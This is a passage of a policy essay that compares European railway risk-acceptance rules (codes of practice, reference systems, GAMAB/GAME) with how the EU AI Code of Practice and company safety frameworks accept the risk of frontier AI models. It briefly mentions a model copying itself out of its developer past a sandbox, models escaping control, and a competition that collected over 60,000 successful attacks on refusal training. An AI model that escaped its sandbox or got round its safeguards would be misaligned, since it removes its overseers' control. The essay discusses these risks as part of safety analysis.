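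Commitment 5 specifies safety measures much more loosely. Samwald and colleagues list filtering training data, training the model to refuse requests and limiting access to vetted users only as examples. The developer chooses whichever measures are "appropriate" and robust enough against attack.

Even Appendix 4 lets the developer decide what kinds of attackers its security should withstand, and several measures apply only "as appropriate". A developer that plans for criminals and one that plans for a foreign intelligence service could both comply, with very different chances of having their model weights stolen. A rail standard would set the level of protection according to the circumstances, as EN 45545 does for sleeping cars.

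### Which AI hazards have a proven control

In rail law, whether a code of practice is relevant depends mainly on whether it has been used successfully in similar cases, so a code for AI would need controls with a record of success. The available record varies greatly between hazards.

Among AI risks, model theft has the best code of practice. Banks, governments and technology companies have used encryption, access controls and background checks for decades, and have learned from many break-ins. Their experience applies reasonably well to protecting model weights, at least against ordinary criminals. It is less reassuring against intelligence services, which have broken into well-defended organisations before. The consequences of theft also differ, because a developer cannot cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen card.

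Appendix 4 extends these controls to a newer hazard, a model copying itself out of the company. The listed measure is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what software can reach. Sandboxes have a long record with ordinary programs, but that record may not apply to a capable model that searches for a way out.

Developers have several controls against biological misuse but little proof that they last. Ziosi and colleagues cite promising evidence that filtering training data can leave a model without knowledge of complex scientific subjects. Methods that remove such knowledge after training work in most situations, but determined users can restore it. A public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Most attacks of this kind would not help anyone build a weapon, but they show that a code of practice could not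 treat refusal training as dependable.

A committee would also struggle to find out which developer's controls work best. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that developers pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which selected users get a model on different terms. No AI-assisted biological catastrophe has happened so far, but this is weak evidence that the controls work, since it might only mean that few people have tried to cause one.

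There is no comparable record for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues note the lack of historical data and consider current techniques for steering a model's behaviour too brittle to give meaningful assurance. The EU Code includes techniques that would provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safeguards, but names no such technique. A committee could write down what careful developers currently do, but it would have no experience to show that this was enough.

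### AI standards in 2026

European standards are at an early stage, and the ones furthest along do not cover frontier models. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards are for "high-risk AI systems", a legal category for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment.

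The work fell so far behind that CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure in October 2025. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote if the earlier consultation has a positive outcome. They then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the procedure could undermine consensus. That would matter for a code of practice, whose authority comes largely from wide agreement among experts.

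CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work and is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A company could meet the standard without deciding how much risk from an AI system is acceptable.

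CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This leaves the same gap as the EU Code, though it may be unavoidable in a document that covers every kind of AI system. The draft also ties the criteria to the system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has. Public consultation on DIN's German edition ended on 11 November 2026.

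*EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to see how the EU Code worked in practice before requesting standards for general-purpose models, a delay that could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. International standards do not fill this gap, because most of those for AI risk management predate frontier models and assume narrower systems.

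### Starting with codes, or freezing immature practice

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of five AI companies with international risk management standards. It found that the standards reflect decades of use in high-stakes industries and require organisations to justify their risk criteria, while the company frameworks often leave the reasons for their thresholds implicit. A shared code could at least make developers state the same information in the same terms, so that a regulator could compare them.

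Developers also do not need a code that covers every risk before they start. As on the railway, they could combine risk acceptance principles, following a code for model theft while estimating the risk of biological misuse explicitly. A security code based on Appendix 4 seems feasible now, if somebody other than the developer specified which attackers the measures must withstand. The code would also give smaller developers tested measures that they could not easily design themselves.

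The objection is that a code could make today's practice permanent before anyone knows whether it works. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, according to the 2025 comparison. AI models change much faster. If a code declared refusal training sufficient against biological misuse, the risk would count as acceptable under the rail rule. Developers would then have no duty to analyse it further and less reason to look for a better safeguard.

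Samwald and colleagues evidently had this problem in mind. They describe the search for effective methods as "an evolving challenge", require evaluations to be at least state of the art, and have developers reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Such wording stays current as methods change, but it leaves the developer to judge what it requires. An assessor can rarely prove that a developer has broken a rule to use appropriate safeguards, for example, whereas a rule to encrypt weights with 256-bit security is easy to check but may one day be inadequate.

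A regulator could avoid part of this dilemma by making a code compulsory without treating compliance as enough to show that the risk is acceptable. The developer would have to secure its weights as specified and still analyse the remaining chance of theft. It would lose the reduction in analysis that attracts railway companies to codes, but complying with a weak code would not be enough for the risk to be accepted. The regulator could accept compliance alone later, for hazards where the controls had built up a record of stopping real attacks.

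## Acceptance by comparison with an existing railway system

If no code of practice covers a hazard, the proposer can look for a similar railway system that already controls it well enough. The proposer then adopts that system's safety requirements instead of deciding from scratch how much risk is acceptable. Because the choice of system determines the safety requirements, most of the rules restrict that choice.

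### What qualifies as a reference system

Under the European Commission's rules, in points 2.4.1 to 2.4.5 of Annex I, the proposer works out whether a reference system covers one, several or all of the hazards. The system must meet four conditions:

- **Safety:** it has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the member state where the change will take place.
- **Functions and interfaces:** these are similar to those of the new system.
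- **Operating conditions:** people use it in a similar way.
- **Environment:** it works in similar surroundings.

Suppose a train operator is buying new regional trains, and one hazard is that a door closes on a passenger's coat and the train drags the passenger along the platform. The operator has run another fleet with the same type of door for eight years without such an accident. The new trains will serve the same line in the same weather, and drivers will close the doors the same way. If the older trains would still get approval, the operator may treat the risk of dragging as acceptable. It derives the requirements for the new doors from the older fleet's safety analyses or records and enters them in the hazard record.

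The operator may shorten its search for hazards, as it could with a code of practice, so a hazard that nobody noticed on the old fleet can also go unnoticed on the new one.

Now suppose the new trains will also stop at curved platforms, where the driver cannot see the rear doors. The old fleet never stopped there, so the operator has to show that the new trains are at least as safe despite this difference. It can follow a code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or use another reference system, such as a company that already has camera monitors at curved platforms. If it cannot show the same level of safety, it needs additional measures, perhaps staff on the platform, and must identify them with a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate rather than another comparison.

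### GAMAB in French law and in EN 50126

France had a comparison rule before the Common Safety Method existed, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Its older name is GAMAB, but French law now uses the term *globalement au moins équivalent* (overall at least equivalent), or GAME, which means much the same.

A decree of 9 May 2003 applied the rule to metros, trams and other guided public transport. It required the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties to be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of existing systems with comparable services. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, quotes this requirement in its guide *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011). A 2017 decree replaced the 2003 decree but kept the principle, and a separate 2012 text set a similar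 rule for the national rail network.

STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the current guide, applies the duty to every new system and every modification, however small, with no equivalent of the European significance test. A company may show that it has met the duty by following recognised technical rules, comparing its system with an existing one, or analysing the risks explicitly. These are essentially the three risk acceptance principles of the Common Safety Method. In France, GAME is therefore the goal, and comparison with a particular system is only one way to show that a company has reached it.

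The European rail standard EN 50126, on reliability and safety, also separates the two ideas. The main text of CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2017) covers the use of a reference system as one of the risk acceptance principles. GAME appears in an annex, beside ALARP and MEM, as a method for defining risk acceptance criteria. The annex is "informative", so it explains but imposes no requirements. The international standards body IEC (2025) kept this arrangement in its own version, published in July, and presents the three methods as examples. A company can therefore comply with the standard without adopting GAME.

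### Trading one hazard against another

"Taken as a whole" suggests that one hazard may grow if another shrinks by more. For example, a metro line might install platform doors and run its trains closer together. Fewer people would fall onto the track, but some would get trapped between the platform doors and the train doors, and collisions would become more likely. The figures below are invented.

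| Hazard | Expected deaths per year before | Expected deaths per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger falls onto the track | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Doors trap or drag a passenger | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Trains collide | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Fire on a train | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **0.70** | **0.48** |

The total falls by almost a third, so the change is acceptable on a simple reading of GAMAB. Under the Common Safety Method, a proposer that used the old line as its reference system would assess each hazard separately. Falls and fires would pass, but doors and collisions have become more dangerous, so the proposer would have to find further measures for them even though the change as a whole saves lives.

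The contrast is less sharp in the legal text. The European Commission ties acceptance to hazards, but where a new system deviates, it requires the *system* to reach the same level of safety. Under explicit risk estimation, the proposer may also judge all the estimated hazards in combination if the risk acceptance criterion allows it. The metro could perhaps make its trade that way, but would then have to estimate the risks and find a criterion for the total.

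French practice is also stricter than the name GAMAB suggests. STRMTG separates "collective" accidents, such as collisions, derailments and fires, from "individual" ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. A company may not make up for higher collective risk by reducing individual risk, because collective accidents are more severe and the public reacts to them more strongly. In the example, the metro might be able to offset the extra deaths at the doors with the fall in platform accidents, since both are individual risks. But it could not offset the higher collision risk this way, and would have to bring it back to 0.06 or lower, for example by improving the signalling.

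Under the 2011 guide, companies demonstrate equivalence separately for each type of accident, and where one type does not pass, trade-offs are allowed within these limits. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* summarises GAME more strictly, as a rule that deviations must neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones. That would rule out all trade-offs, which is hard to reconcile with the decrees' reference to an *overall* level of safety.

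STRMTG also limits what the overall comparison can include. A new tram line may save lives because people leave their cars at home, but the company cannot count these lives. STRMTG argues that counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future transport systems. For example, a tram line that killed two passengers a year could pass because it prevented three deaths on the roads.

In France, STRMTG considers a purely numerical justification, such as a table of expected deaths, unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors interact. It finds numbers more useful for a single function, such as detecting an obstruction in a door.

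### Why an old, unsafe system cannot be the measure

An existing system's long use is not enough to justify building a new one like it. Until the early 2000s, many British commuter trains had doors that passengers could open while the train was moving. The decades these trains had spent in service would not have justified buying new trains with the same doors.

The reference system must be one that would still qualify for approval. An old system may keep running because replacing it at once would be too expensive, but this does not make it an acceptable model for a new one. As approval standards become stricter, the oldest and least safe systems can no longer be used for comparison.

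The French rule of 2003 had no such clause and required equivalence with the existing level of safety, whatever that was. The 2017 decree added that the comparison must take account of developments in good engineering practice and experience with the systems concerned. Even under the 2003 rule, STRMTG had held that matching an unsatisfactory system could not justify putting a new one into service.

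STRMTG now requires the reference system to have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It prefers reference systems that entered service recently. The company must also list every difference between today's technical rules and those that applied to the reference system, and either correct or justify each one. A metro should be compared with a metro, and a tram with a tram. STRMTG doubts that there is always a comparable system for the way a tram line fits into city streets, since traffic, speeds and road users differ from place to place.

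Two years of operation may not reveal defects that rarely cause accidents. A defect that causes an accident once in 50 years on average has about a 96% chance of causing none in two years. The good record is therefore mainly evidence against frequent problems, and the check against current rules has to cover the rarer ones. That check needs an authority with up-to-date standards for this kind of system, and this need would also be a difficulty for comparisons between AI models.

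### The premise that the present railway is safe

Van Veen observes that the Common Safety Method deals with changes to something that already exists. "The premise is that the current situation is safe," he writes. He does not develop the point, but it applies especially to reference systems, because the comparison carries the existing level of risk over to the new system without testing whether that level was right.

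For most railway changes this seems reasonable. Van Veen's example of a simple comparison is the station platform, which builders have made in more or less the same way for over 170 years. In 2014 he believed that the railways of Western Europe were safe enough, because serious accidents were very rare, but he doubted that this would last as systems became more complex and changed fundamentally. He gives no data for his claim that accident risk grows almost exponentially with complexity, but his doubt does not depend on the exact rate.

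A fundamental change may have no similar system to use as a reference. The proposer then has to estimate the risk, and van Veen warns that people who analyse something totally new can overlook what later turns out to be extremely relevant, because they can identify only the risks they can imagine.

A change can also remove something that made the old system safe but that no one had recorded. A train guard's official duty may be to close the doors, but the guard might also notice a drunk passenger near the platform edge. The old system's accident record reflects both, while a list of the guard's functions probably includes only closing the doors.

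Small errors can also add up. Suppose a railway makes 20 changes, each time using the previous system as the reference. If each new system is 3% more dangerous than the last, which is too little to detect, the final system is about 80% more dangerous than the first. STRMTG's preference for recent reference systems keeps the comparison in line with current standards, but it could also lead to more of these successive comparisons. The railway could guard against this by occasionally comparing the latest system with the original or with a fixed limit.

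### The human driver as a reference system

Driverless trains whose obstacle detection uses machine learning are probably the hardest test of the rule. Driverless metros have run for more than a decade, but on closed tracks that keep people and objects out. Regional trains run on open lines, where they may meet a person, a fallen tree or a landslide. In *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on a German research project, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß found no product on the market for fully automatic operation on such lines. They consider conventional automation inadequate for recognising obstacles and see great potential in AI.

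Machine learning makes the safety argument harder. Engineers can check that the rules in a conventional program are complete and that programmers have coded them correctly. A learned model can give wrong answers even if its code has no errors, because its output depends on parameters learned from data.

There are also no standards for this task that could serve as a code of practice, so *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) concludes that only comparison with the driver and explicit risk estimation remain. Both need data on how well the system detects obstacles and predicts collisions. An explicit estimate also needs the timetable, the route geometry, the train's braking properties, the probability of obstacles and the consequences of hitting them.

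*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies explicit risk estimation to a design for low-speed freight trains. The final version of the design has three independent modules, each with two detection channels, and a voter that combines their results. The paper concludes that such a design can justify high confidence even with realistic errors in the neural networks. But this result depends on the modules failing independently, and fog or low sun might affect all of them at once.

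*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), from the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, a federal institute, argues for comparison with the driver. A computer will not replace everything a driver does, but the Regulation requires only *similar* functions and interfaces. The paper reports a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye, so a system that uses one needs a fairly simple comparison for each function it takes over. A system with different sensors deviates from the reference, and the proposer has to show in another way that it is at least as safe. Both cases require knowing how well drivers perform.

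France now also applies GAME to automated road transport, as STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* explains. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes an alternative called positive risk balance, under which an automated vehicle must pose *less* risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver.

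### How well drivers detect obstacles

Safety records would be the most realistic evidence, but railway operators rarely publish them. Tagiew and Balaji cite one analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. Drivers avoided about 28% of collisions with obstacles in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

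These figures are low largely because trains need so long to stop. In German field experiments, drivers detected a person on the track at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. A train at 160 km/h covers 240 metres in just over five seconds. If it brakes at a steady 1 metre per second squared, it needs almost a kilometre to stop.

To obtain more data, the institute funded simulator experiments with 43 qualified drivers, who had between seven and ten years of experience on average. Cubes with sides of 90 or 180 centimetres appeared on or beside the track when the train was about 800 metres away. Some were the orange of German railway safety jackets, and others were a less visible brown. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h under different train protection systems and sounded the horn when they saw a cube. The researchers recorded the reaction time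 and remaining distance for each of 711 reactions.

The data do not include the number of cubes that drivers missed. Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that the probability of a miss cannot be zero, and suggest deriving it from the raw data or running new experiments. The missing count is a serious gap for a safety comparison, because a detection system could react faster than drivers to what it detects and still miss people more often than they do.

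The experiments probably also overstate drivers' performance. Obstacles were far more frequent than on a real railway, where a driver may go for months without meeting one. The drivers also knew what to look for, and the cubes appeared only on straight track. A target for a machine based on these simulator results might therefore be stricter than the performance that today's railway relies on.

The accident figures raise the opposite concern, because a machine that avoided only 12% of collisions would match the driver if the conditions were comparable. Railways accept this rate because they rely mainly on keeping people and objects off the track. The driver has proved acceptable as part of that arrangement, and nobody has separately decided that avoiding 12% of collisions is good enough. Van Veen's premise therefore also applies to the machine.

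A driver and a machine could also miss the same number of people on average but make different mistakes. The driver may miss a person in the dark whom the machine would detect, while the machine may miss a person in an unusual posture in daylight. Comparing only the total number of misses resembles GAMAB. In a hazard-by-hazard comparison, the proposer would have to treat the new kind of mistake as a deviation and deal with it separately.

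### What the safe.trAIn project could not show

The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and developed methods for arguing that an AI-based detection system is safe. The project focused on detecting people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train. According to Meller and colleagues, the partners aimed to produce a prototype and a concept for a safety proof, not a complete proof. They planned to test the system mainly in simulation because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange. Delays in obtaining test data contributed to a three-month extension.

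One of the project's methods starts from known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels in the training data. Engineers turn each weakness into verifiable requirements and then collect evidence that the requirements are met. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates this on a component that decides whether each pixel of a camera image belongs to the track. Such evidence can show that engineers have dealt with a known weakness, but not how often the whole system will miss a person.

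The inspection company TÜV Rheinland examined an example safety case for the project. Röhrig and Walter (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, report that the existing rail standards can in principle apply to machine learning if extended or interpreted for the case at hand. But in tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. They also found that the safety argument relied heavily on tests, which could represent such a complex system only to a limited extent, and that some of the tools for checking the AI were not adequately qualified.

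The poor detection results concern one prototype, and a better model might well overcome them, but the limits of testing would remain. If the test scenes do not represent the real line, a good score in them cannot establish that the machine is at least as safe there as a driver. The most important figure for drivers, the rate at which they miss obstacles, is also uncertain.

Work since then has not closed this gap. *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's results as foundations for safe use, including a concept for the safety proof. In another project, AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn have tested a fully automated train. A Siemens executive told Global Railway Review that the project shows fully automated driving is feasible on open lines. For approval, however, the project is still laying the groundwork for a future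 process. To use the driver as the reference system in that process, the proposer would need failure rates for both the driver and the machine under similar conditions.

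## Comparing a new AI model with earlier models, rival models or no AI

Developers of a new AI model can usually compare it with their own previous model, which gives them a closer reference than the builder of a driverless train has. The EU Code of Practice has a rule for such comparisons. Several companies also compare their models with competitors' models, and researchers have compared people who use AI with people who do not.

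### Safe reference models in the EU Code

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the developer picks a "safe reference model" and shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". It does this separately for each systemic risk, so a model may pass on cyberattack risk but fail on biological weapons risk. This is closer to the hazard-by-hazard comparison in rail law than to GAMAB, which compares systems as a whole.

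Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the reference model:

- **History:** it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise it must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report.
- **Visibility:** the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer would need everything required for a full assessment, including the weights.
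- **No contrary evidence:** the developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- **Scenarios:** the developer does not foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- **Benchmarks:** the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which are quick standard tests. The developer may disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk.
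- **Features:** the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The table compares these rules with those for a rail reference system.

| Rail law | EU Code |
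|---|---|
| The reference has proved acceptably safe in use | The reference was on the market before 10 July 2025 or has completed the full assessment |
| It would still qualify for approval today | No equivalent, though new evidence can end a model's status as a reference |
| Functions and interfaces are similar | Benchmark scores are no higher, and no known difference materially increases the risk |
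| Operating conditions and environment are similar | No materially different risk scenario is foreseeable |
| If the new system deviates, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe | If the new model fails a condition, the developer gets no exemptions |
| If the comparison succeeds, the risk is acceptable | If the comparison succeeds, the developer may skip some external checks and reports |

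The date condition is much less demanding than its rail counterpart. STRMTG expects two years of operation without signs of a safety defect, whereas a model released in June 2025 needs neither a good safety record nor a past assessment. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable, but a developer that did little testing will have few such grounds. The date condition will matter less over time, because few new models, apart from small and cheap ones, will be as weak as those of mid-2025.

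The comparison also depends on limited evidence. A train operator can search eight years of records for cases of passengers caught in doors. No similar record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the developer has to use test scores. Two models might both answer 60% of the questions in a virology test correctly, even though only the newer one can guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. The developer has to account for that difference if it knows about it, but a quick benchmark might not reveal it.

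The number of users can also affect risk. Samwald and colleagues list it as a source of systemic risk, but not among the features to compare under Appendix 2. If a new model has the same abilities as the reference but is cheaper and attracts ten times as many users, there could be ten times as many attempts at misuse.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. It has to act sooner if it concludes that the new model's own risk is unacceptable.

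### What the comparison lets a developer skip

The EU Code uses the comparison for a narrower purpose than rail law does. Commitment 4, which covers the acceptance of risk, does not mention similarly safe models, so the developer must still judge the new model against its own acceptance criteria. The exemptions appear elsewhere in the Code:

- The developer does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for the full assessment (Appendix 3.5).
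- It does not have to give such evaluators free access to the model after release (Measure 3.5).
- It can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified (Measure 7.6).
- It does not have to publish a summary of that report, or a summary of its safety framework if all its models qualify (Measure 10.2).

In return, the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

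These exemptions make some sense, because qualified evaluators are scarce and their time is better used on models with new abilities. But the exemptions rely on the developer's own tests, and outside evaluators might find a difference that the developer has missed. On the railway, the independent assessment body still checks the comparison. The AI Office can question the developer's reasoning, but it would have to start from the developer's account.

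### Models more capable than any before

Companies release a new frontier model largely because it can do more than the last one. Such a model will usually score higher on at least some of the relevant benchmarks, so it cannot qualify as similarly safe for those risks. The developer must then carry out all the Code's duties and apply its own acceptance criteria. Appendix 2 gives no guidance on how much additional capability or risk would be acceptable.

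OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level, so even a perfect safety record for those models could not show that it was safe to release a model with this ability. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards instead.

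A railway in a similar position could still show, for instance, that better brakes make a faster train as safe as a slower one. An AI developer might likewise argue that better safeguards make up for greater capability. But the developer would then have to know how much the new abilities increase the risk and how much the safeguards reduce it, which amounts to the explicit risk estimate that the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

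### The security exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 of the EU Code, on security, does not apply at all to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, so expensive protection for its weights would achieve little.

This exemption goes further than those in Appendix 2, because it removes the duty to have safeguards as well as duties to provide evidence. The downloadable model does not have to be a safe reference model, and its developer need not have signed the Code or assessed any risks. A company that publishes the weights of a powerful model can therefore end the security duties of every signatory whose model is weaker.

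Samwald and colleagues do not define "inferior" or require a comparison for each risk here, though they do require one in Appendix 2. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing proteins. Read cautiously, the exemption would not cover such a model, because its theft could still give someone a dangerous new ability.

The argument about theft also does not justify dropping all the security measures, which include checking training data for signs of tampering. If an attacker secretly altered a model that a hospital uses, having a better model available for download would not help the hospital.

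### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The exemption is an example of reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, contrasts this with absolute risk, the total risk. It describes marginal risk as a sensible measure in general and usually the easier of the two to estimate. It also cites GAMAB as a precedent from transport.

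The result of the comparison depends heavily on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose that a group planning a biological attack would have a 3% chance of succeeding if it used a new model.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and textbooks, no AI | 1.0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| The developer's last model | 2.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
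| The best rival model | 2.8% | 0.2 percentage points |

The developer could truthfully report either that its model triples the group's chances or that it makes almost no difference.

The chance of success without AI changes slowly, but the other two baselines rise whenever a company releases a more capable model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company frameworks compare new models with the current state of the art, including other AI models, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

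A developer can keep the baseline from rising by fixing it at a particular date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it enables a well-funded team to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 does not change the comparison.

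### Clauses that refer to competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones.
- **Anthropic** might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.
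- **Google DeepMind** could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.
- **Meta** applied its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".
- **Microsoft** considered how much a model added to available tools, including models with downloadable weights.
- **Amazon** looked for a material advantage over public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

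The OpenAI clause has the strictest conditions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Meta's wording has the odd consequence that if two companies each offer a model that could enable the same attack, neither model meets the threshold, because the attack could still happen using the other. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about legal liability, using the example of a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some countries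 would hold every operator liable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the Microsoft clause for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Anthropic has since replaced its clause. In the policy in force since 8 July 2026, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and cites marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If marginal risk played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must approve the report.

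The new policy also uses comparisons to make safeguards stricter. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. This seems a fair reading when a reckless competitor is level or ahead, since neither promise applies and the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause.

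In May 2026, OpenAI described its framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and it applied the framework to Astra in September. But Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, so the clause on competitors may change.

### When weaker safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged

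A company that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor has to know how capable the competitor's model is, how well that model's safeguards work, and whether matching them would increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of these things.

Even a developer's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. It would know much less about a competitor's model. A company might underestimate the protection around a rival model because competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and it might overestimate the danger because published test results may exaggerate what the model can do. Either error could lead the company to relax its own standards too much.

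The kind of harm also affects whether the total risk stays the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the total stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since one model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code. Attackers might also know only the most famous model, so its safeguards would still matter even if a more dangerous model were available.

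Accidents depend more directly on the number of people exposed. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that removes the safeguards from its own chatbot exposes its users to the same harm. For loss of control, each model might be a separate source of danger. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

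Williams and colleagues also describe a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor slows this race but does not prevent it. If a competitor halves its safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be slightly stricter.

### How small increases accumulate

Standards can also slip without a race. Suppose that a rule accepts any new model that increases the total risk by no more than 5% over the models already available. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is

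R<sub>n</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> × 1.05<sup>n</sup>

where R<sub>0</sub> is the risk at the start. The risk doubles when 1.05<sup>n</sup> = 2, which gives *n* = ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14 releases. After 28 releases it is almost four times the original. Five companies that each released three models a year would double the risk in about a year, and none of them would have broken the rule.

Small increases in risk can add up in the same way on a railway, but they could add up much faster in AI, because several companies release models every year and each release raises the baseline for all the others.

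A fixed baseline would stop the process at the second release. If the rule allowed no more than 5% above the starting risk, a second 5% increase would bring the total to about 10% and fail. Companies could then release more capable models only if they or others had reduced the risk elsewhere.

The moving baseline also gives developers a reason to split a large increase in risk into smaller ones. A developer whose new model would add 10% to the baseline risk could first release an intermediate version that adds 5%, and then the full model, which adds just under 5% to the new baseline. The additionality criterion in European rail law prevents this by making the proposer consider recent small changes together. An industry-wide limit on the annual increase in risk would have a similar effect, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among the companies.

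The calculation assumes that each release uses its full allowance and that nothing reduces the risk in the meantime. In practice, developers may improve their safeguards, software companies may fix the flaws that models find, and governments may prepare better for epidemics. The risk could grow more slowly or even fall. But a regulator who checked only the latest increase could not tell how the overall risk had changed.

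The EU Code offers some protection against such a chain. A reference model that was not on the market before July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it probably cannot serve as the next reference. But a developer can still fully assess a somewhat more dangerous model, accept it under its own criteria and use it as the new reference.

### Arguments for and against marginal risk

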